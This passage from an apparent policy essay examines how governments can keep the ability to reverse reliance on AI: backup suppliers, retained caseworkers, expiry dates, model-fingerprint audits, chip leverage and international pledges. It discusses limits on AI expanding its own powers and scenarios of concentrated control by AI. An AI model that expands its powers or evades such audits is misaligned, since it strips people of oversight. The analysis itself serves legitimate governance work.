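This costs $13 million a year, so the ministry still saves $32 million. Suppose that leaving the main supplier in a hurry would cost $300 million without these preparations and $20 million with them. They pay for themselves if the chance of having to leave in any given year is above

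13 ÷ (300 − 20) ≈ 4.6%.

The calculation leaves out the effect on the supplier. If leaving costs $300 million, the supplier could double its $15 million fee, and the ministry would have to pay the higher fee for 20 years before leaving became cheaper.

The caseworkers' knowledge is the hardest thing to get back. Suppose the first year goes well, the finance ministry freezes hiring, and a fifth of the remaining caseworkers leave every year. Deciding all claims by hand would again require 1,000 caseworkers, and each experienced one can train five recruits every six months.

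| Years since the freeze | Experienced caseworkers left | Time to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 year |
| 3 | 51 | 2 years |
| 5 | 33 | 3 years |
| 7 | 21 | 5 years |
| 10 | 11 | 9 years |

Rebuilding would be faster than the later figures if recruits train others, or slower if the trainers keep leaving. Still, after seven years, rebuilding would take longer than a four-year term, even though nobody decided to make the arrangement permanent. The second supplier could take over much sooner, but the ministry would need experienced people to judge whether its decisions were right.

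Suppose a court finds in the fifth year that the AI has been refusing valid claims. If the ministry has kept up all the preparations in the first table, it moves urgent claims to the caseworkers and the second supplier that week, and the rest within three months. If it has let the preparations lapse, it has 33 caseworkers, no second supplier, and a copy of the data that nobody has tried to load. It then asks the court for three years to move the claims, and the company that made the mistakes keeps assessing them in the meantime.

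Nobody needs bad intentions to let this happen, because each preparation looks like waste in a year when nothing goes wrong. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, argue that organisations under pressure to save time and money will keep moving work to the most efficient system, until human review is only a formality. They would forbid AI to make decisions that are very costly to reverse, to control critical resources directly, or to expand its own powers without outside approval. Such limits make sense even for a very reliable system. If each of two million decisions a year has a one-in-a-million chance of causing irreversible harm, the chance of at least one such harm in a year is

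1 − (1 − 0.000001)^2,000,000 ≈ 86%.

Shu and Wei also offer a proof that their limits would keep humans in control, but it assumes the limits hold, and most of the problem is the pressure to relax them. An outside auditor could help by publishing how long each year's drill took and how many caseworker posts are vacant, and a postponed drill would be an early warning.

These preparations may be easier to fund because they also help against hackers. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, suffered a cyberattack in late November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that the attack's speed and nature suggested that the hackers used AI tools. A bill would make essential services such as health and water report serious attacks within 24 hours, but the government has promised only to review whether the rules should cover its own services.

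### Who could remove each safeguard

Other safeguards keep a whole country's options open, and each can disappear as quietly as the ministry's caseworkers did. The table lists who could remove each one and what outsiders might notice.

| Safeguard | Who could remove it | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry dates | A legislature that renews powers automatically, or a leader who has replaced its members | Renewals without debate, or officials using a power after it has expired |
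| Several suppliers | A ministry cutting costs, or a supplier that buys its rival | Cancelled drills and longer switching times |
| The best AI for legislatures and courts | An executive that restricts a model, or a developer that supplies a weaker version | Worse results than the executive's version on the same questions |
| Law-following AI | Anyone who can retrain the model or change its instructions | A mismatch between the model in use and the one auditors approved |
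| Computing power in several democracies | Countries that control the supply of chips | Delayed export licences and ageing data centres |
| Open-weight models | Developers that stop publishing them, or governments that ban them | No new releases |
| Slower development | Any company or country that secretly speeds up | Unexplained computing and electricity use |
| Constitutional rights | Courts that reinterpret them, or legislatures that amend them | A public ruling or vote |

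### Expiry dates and temporary commitments

An expiry date makes a leader win a vote to keep an emergency power, instead of making opponents win one to end it.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress gave the American government wider surveillance powers. Some had expiry dates, which Congress extended several times. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA was using one of these temporary powers to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. The power expired on June 1, 2015, and a law signed the next day required the agency to end the bulk collection within six months. Because the power had an expiry date, Congress had to decide what to do about the programme after Snowden exposed it.

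An expiry date does not constrain a leader who controls the people voting on renewal. Germany's Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years. By then every member of parliament owed their seat to the Nazi party, and they renewed the act.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that every major new law or institution should expire unless it is renewed. The satellite network Intelsat began this way, under interim agreements. Talks on permanent agreements started five years later, and those agreements took effect four years after that. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary.

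MacAskill also suggests that a law could expire after a set amount of computation instead of a set number of years. A law could similarly expire after a set amount of measured AI progress. At Epoch AI's trend of 14 index points a year, AI would advance 28 points during a two-year emergency power. If progress were seven times faster, that would take about three and a half months. A legislature could end the power after two years or 28 points, whichever came first. An independent body would have to measure the progress, because a government that wanted to keep its powers would prefer a low score. That body would need access to unreleased models.

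### Commitments that should be hard to reverse

MacAskill quotes Thomas Jefferson, who wrote to James Madison that every constitution and every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". Madison replied that such frequent revision would encourage factions and weaken respect for the government. Automatic expiry could also help a leader concentrate power. If free elections and the right to a fair trial expired every 19 years, a leader who controlled parliament at that time could end them by letting them lapse.

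It therefore matters whose choices a commitment takes away. A permanent ban on cancelling elections removes one choice from whoever is in office and lets voters keep changing their minds. Germany's 1949 constitution similarly puts human dignity and the basic principles of democracy beyond amendment. By contrast, a contract that gives one company control of the army's AI for 50 years keeps future voters from changing course.

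Even a permanent rule needs someone to enforce it. The constitution of Honduras banned presidents from seeking re-election and didn't allow the ban to be amended. In 2015 the country's Supreme Court set the ban aside, and President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term in 2017.

MacAskill would use temporary commitments where people don't yet know enough to decide well, such as on the rights of AI systems, the use of resources in space, and the governance of a national or international project to build AGI. This division seems sensible, because centuries of experience show what happens when rulers can cancel elections, but nobody has run such a project before.

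### Access to the best AI, and AI that follows the law

A law could entitle legislatures and courts to use the same models as the executive, starting on the same day, so that a president's advisers wouldn't have much better AI than the other branches. Those branches would need their own contracts and budgets, and neither the executive nor the developer should be able to read their conversations with the models. The law would also have to protect their access during an emergency, since the June order against Anthropic made the company switch its models off for everyone.

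The public needs good advice too. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* proposes giving AI assistants a fiduciary duty, like a lawyer's, to put their users' interests ahead of their provider's. This would make hidden bias illegal, but courts could enforce the duty only if someone noticed the bias.

Cotra and MacAskill both want AI that follows the law. Such AI would protect even people who had no access to it, but it is difficult to train AI to follow the law reliably. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems.

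Independent audits can make tampering harder. Once auditors approve a model for the army, they can calculate its digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one of the model's weights. They can compare it with the fingerprint of the model the army is running. A match doesn't prove that the approved model would follow the law. The fingerprint also stays the same if someone gives the model new instructions, so auditors would need records of those too. The legislature should appoint the auditors, because a president could dismiss auditors who reported to the executive.

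### Suppliers, chips and open models

MacAskill recommends that armies buy AI from several providers, but changing supplier can still be slow. The Pentagon's move away from Anthropic was about two-thirds complete after roughly four months, even though the department had strong political backing and other suppliers to choose from. A ministry without those advantages may not be able to leave in 90 days, even if its contract permits it.

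Small countries have less bargaining power. At a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados in November, Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off its access to a developer's models in an emergency. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) quotes her saying this must be "a condition of the sale". Her proposal would give Barbados the authority to stop using the models, but the country would also need a way to run its banks and hospitals without them.

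Countries can keep some leverage by owning part of what AI needs. MacAskill notes that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan host essential parts of the chip supply chain. Chip factories and their machines take a long time to build, so these countries would have considerable bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion. They could increase it by building more data centres and factories more advanced than TSMC's in Germany, whose chips will be far behind those used for leading AI. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of AI chips for poorer countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

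Having a data centre in a country guarantees little if a foreign company runs it. The host government should find out whether the centre could keep working after its owner, or the owner's government, ordered it to stop.

The benefits ministry could download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers as a second source of AI, and no company could later cut off its access. The model would fall behind newer ones, but assessing benefit claims doesn't require the best AI. Using an older model would hurt legislatures and courts more, because they would be facing an executive with better models.

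Keep The Future Human doubts that open models will do much to counter concentrated power, because Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite open alternatives. But Linux, which is open, runs most of the world's web servers, so anyone with the right skills can run one without Microsoft. Open software didn't stop a few companies from becoming dominant, but it gave their customers an alternative.

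### Slower development

Slowing AI down would give every institution more time. If an advantage doubled every eight months instead of every four, it would take about 27 months instead of 13 to grow tenfold. That would be long enough for some legislatures to pass a law and start enforcing it.

The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for a slowdown in AI development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed. President Trump played down the risk from AI in September, according to CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026).

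The main obstacle to slowing AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. The United States and China might both prefer a slower pace, but each could gain by racing ahead while the other waited. MacAskill is cautiously optimistic because the two countries would face this choice repeatedly and spy on each other, so cheating would probably be detected and punished. They could agree on how many chips or power stations to build each year, which is fairly easy to check. He admits that better algorithms are much harder to control and might produce very rapid progress even without new chips.

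A country could also slow down alone if it were far enough ahead to pause safely, but such a lead is itself a concentration of power. MacAskill accepts this and prefers either a lead shared by a coalition of democracies or one spread across several companies within a country.

Keep The Future Human argues that it is safer to err by waiting, since people can still build very powerful AI later but can't undo a disaster. This argument is strong on safety but weaker on power, because a long delay would leave existing autocrats in place and give whoever enforced it authority over everyone else's research. Some people would also die of diseases that faster progress might have cured.

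### When safeguards get in each other's way

Wider access to powerful AI increases the risk of misuse. Suppose each institution that holds a copy of a dangerous model has a 1% chance of leaking it in any year. With ten institutions, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%, and with 100 it is 63%. Letting institutions use a model on the developer's servers avoids most of this risk but lets the developer cut them off. As a compromise, a court could hold a sealed copy on computers with no internet connection and use it only if the legislature lost its access. Open-weight models don't allow such a compromise because, as Keep The Future Human points out, users can usually remove the safeguards.

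Governments that supervise AI closely to prevent misuse gain power themselves. Windows on Theory, whose author works on AI safety, warns that real threats have often become reasons to take away people's freedom. America did have many Soviet spies in the McCarthy era, and the NSA was dealing with real terrorists when Snowden worked there. The essay concludes that no company, government or AI should have a monopoly on intelligence, and doubts that centralised control would ever lead to a decentralised future. Keep The Future Human is more willing to restrict the most dangerous systems, provided that public or nonprofit developers spread the benefits of the rest. Under either approach, someone would have to supervise the supervisors. Giving that role to a legislature with its own experts and AI would make it harder for a government to turn safety rules into a means of control.

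Competition among several developers with similar abilities can let them check one another, but it also gives them reasons to skip tests, as OpenAI's employees found when the release schedule took priority over their warnings about monitoring. Safety rules that applied to every company would reduce this pressure, but each new rule makes it harder for small companies to survive.

Publicity is the hardest of these risks to judge. People can't resist a concentration of power they haven't heard of, but a warning that the leading AI developer could dominate the world might persuade ambitious people to try. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles, but the United States went on to deploy about a thousand Minuteman missiles. The comparison is imperfect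 because the people who gave the warnings wanted a build-up, but it does suggest that fear of falling behind can outlast the evidence for it. Campaigners could reduce the risk by publicising specific safeguards along with the danger, and by leaving out details that would help someone plan a coup.

### What the international proposals would require

Three international efforts in late 2026 addressed some of these problems, and only one has produced a text that governments and companies have signed.

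The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security dates from November 9. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies backing it at the time. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine governments, including Britain and Japan. Two weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government had signed. The United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the original signatories.

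Developers who signed the declaration promised to be able to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. This is its most useful promise, because many rules don't cover internal use. But the developer controls the shutdown, and the declaration doesn't let a court or regulator order one. Developers also agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which makes it easy to refuse. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers. The declaration sets no deadlines, penalties or shared limits on risk, and it doesn't mention one company or government gaining too much power. Macron wants countries to make acceptance of its principles a condition of selling AI in their markets, which would give companies a much stronger reason to comply.

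At the close of the Barbados summit on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called AI "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind". He asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with common testing, basic transparency and independent oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that the companies that build AI must also be held accountable, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). So far, nobody is obliged to act on these requests or even to attend the talks. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold countries to the timetable.

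Britain's Manchester Compact is still a proposal. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to agree on it during Britain's presidency in 2027. It would cover human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and protection against harmful uses. The AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The G20 works by consensus and its declarations aren't legally binding, so even a successful compact would need national laws to enforce it. An army of robots that obeyed one prime minister would satisfy Burnham's central principle that humans must always retain control over AI, so the compact would also have to specify which humans are in control and who can overrule them.

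Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek an international agreement before introducing its own AI law. If the G20 agreed at the end of 2027 and Parliament needed another year, the law would arrive about 25 months after Burnham's announcement. If a developer's advantage doubled every four months, it would grow about 76-fold in that time.
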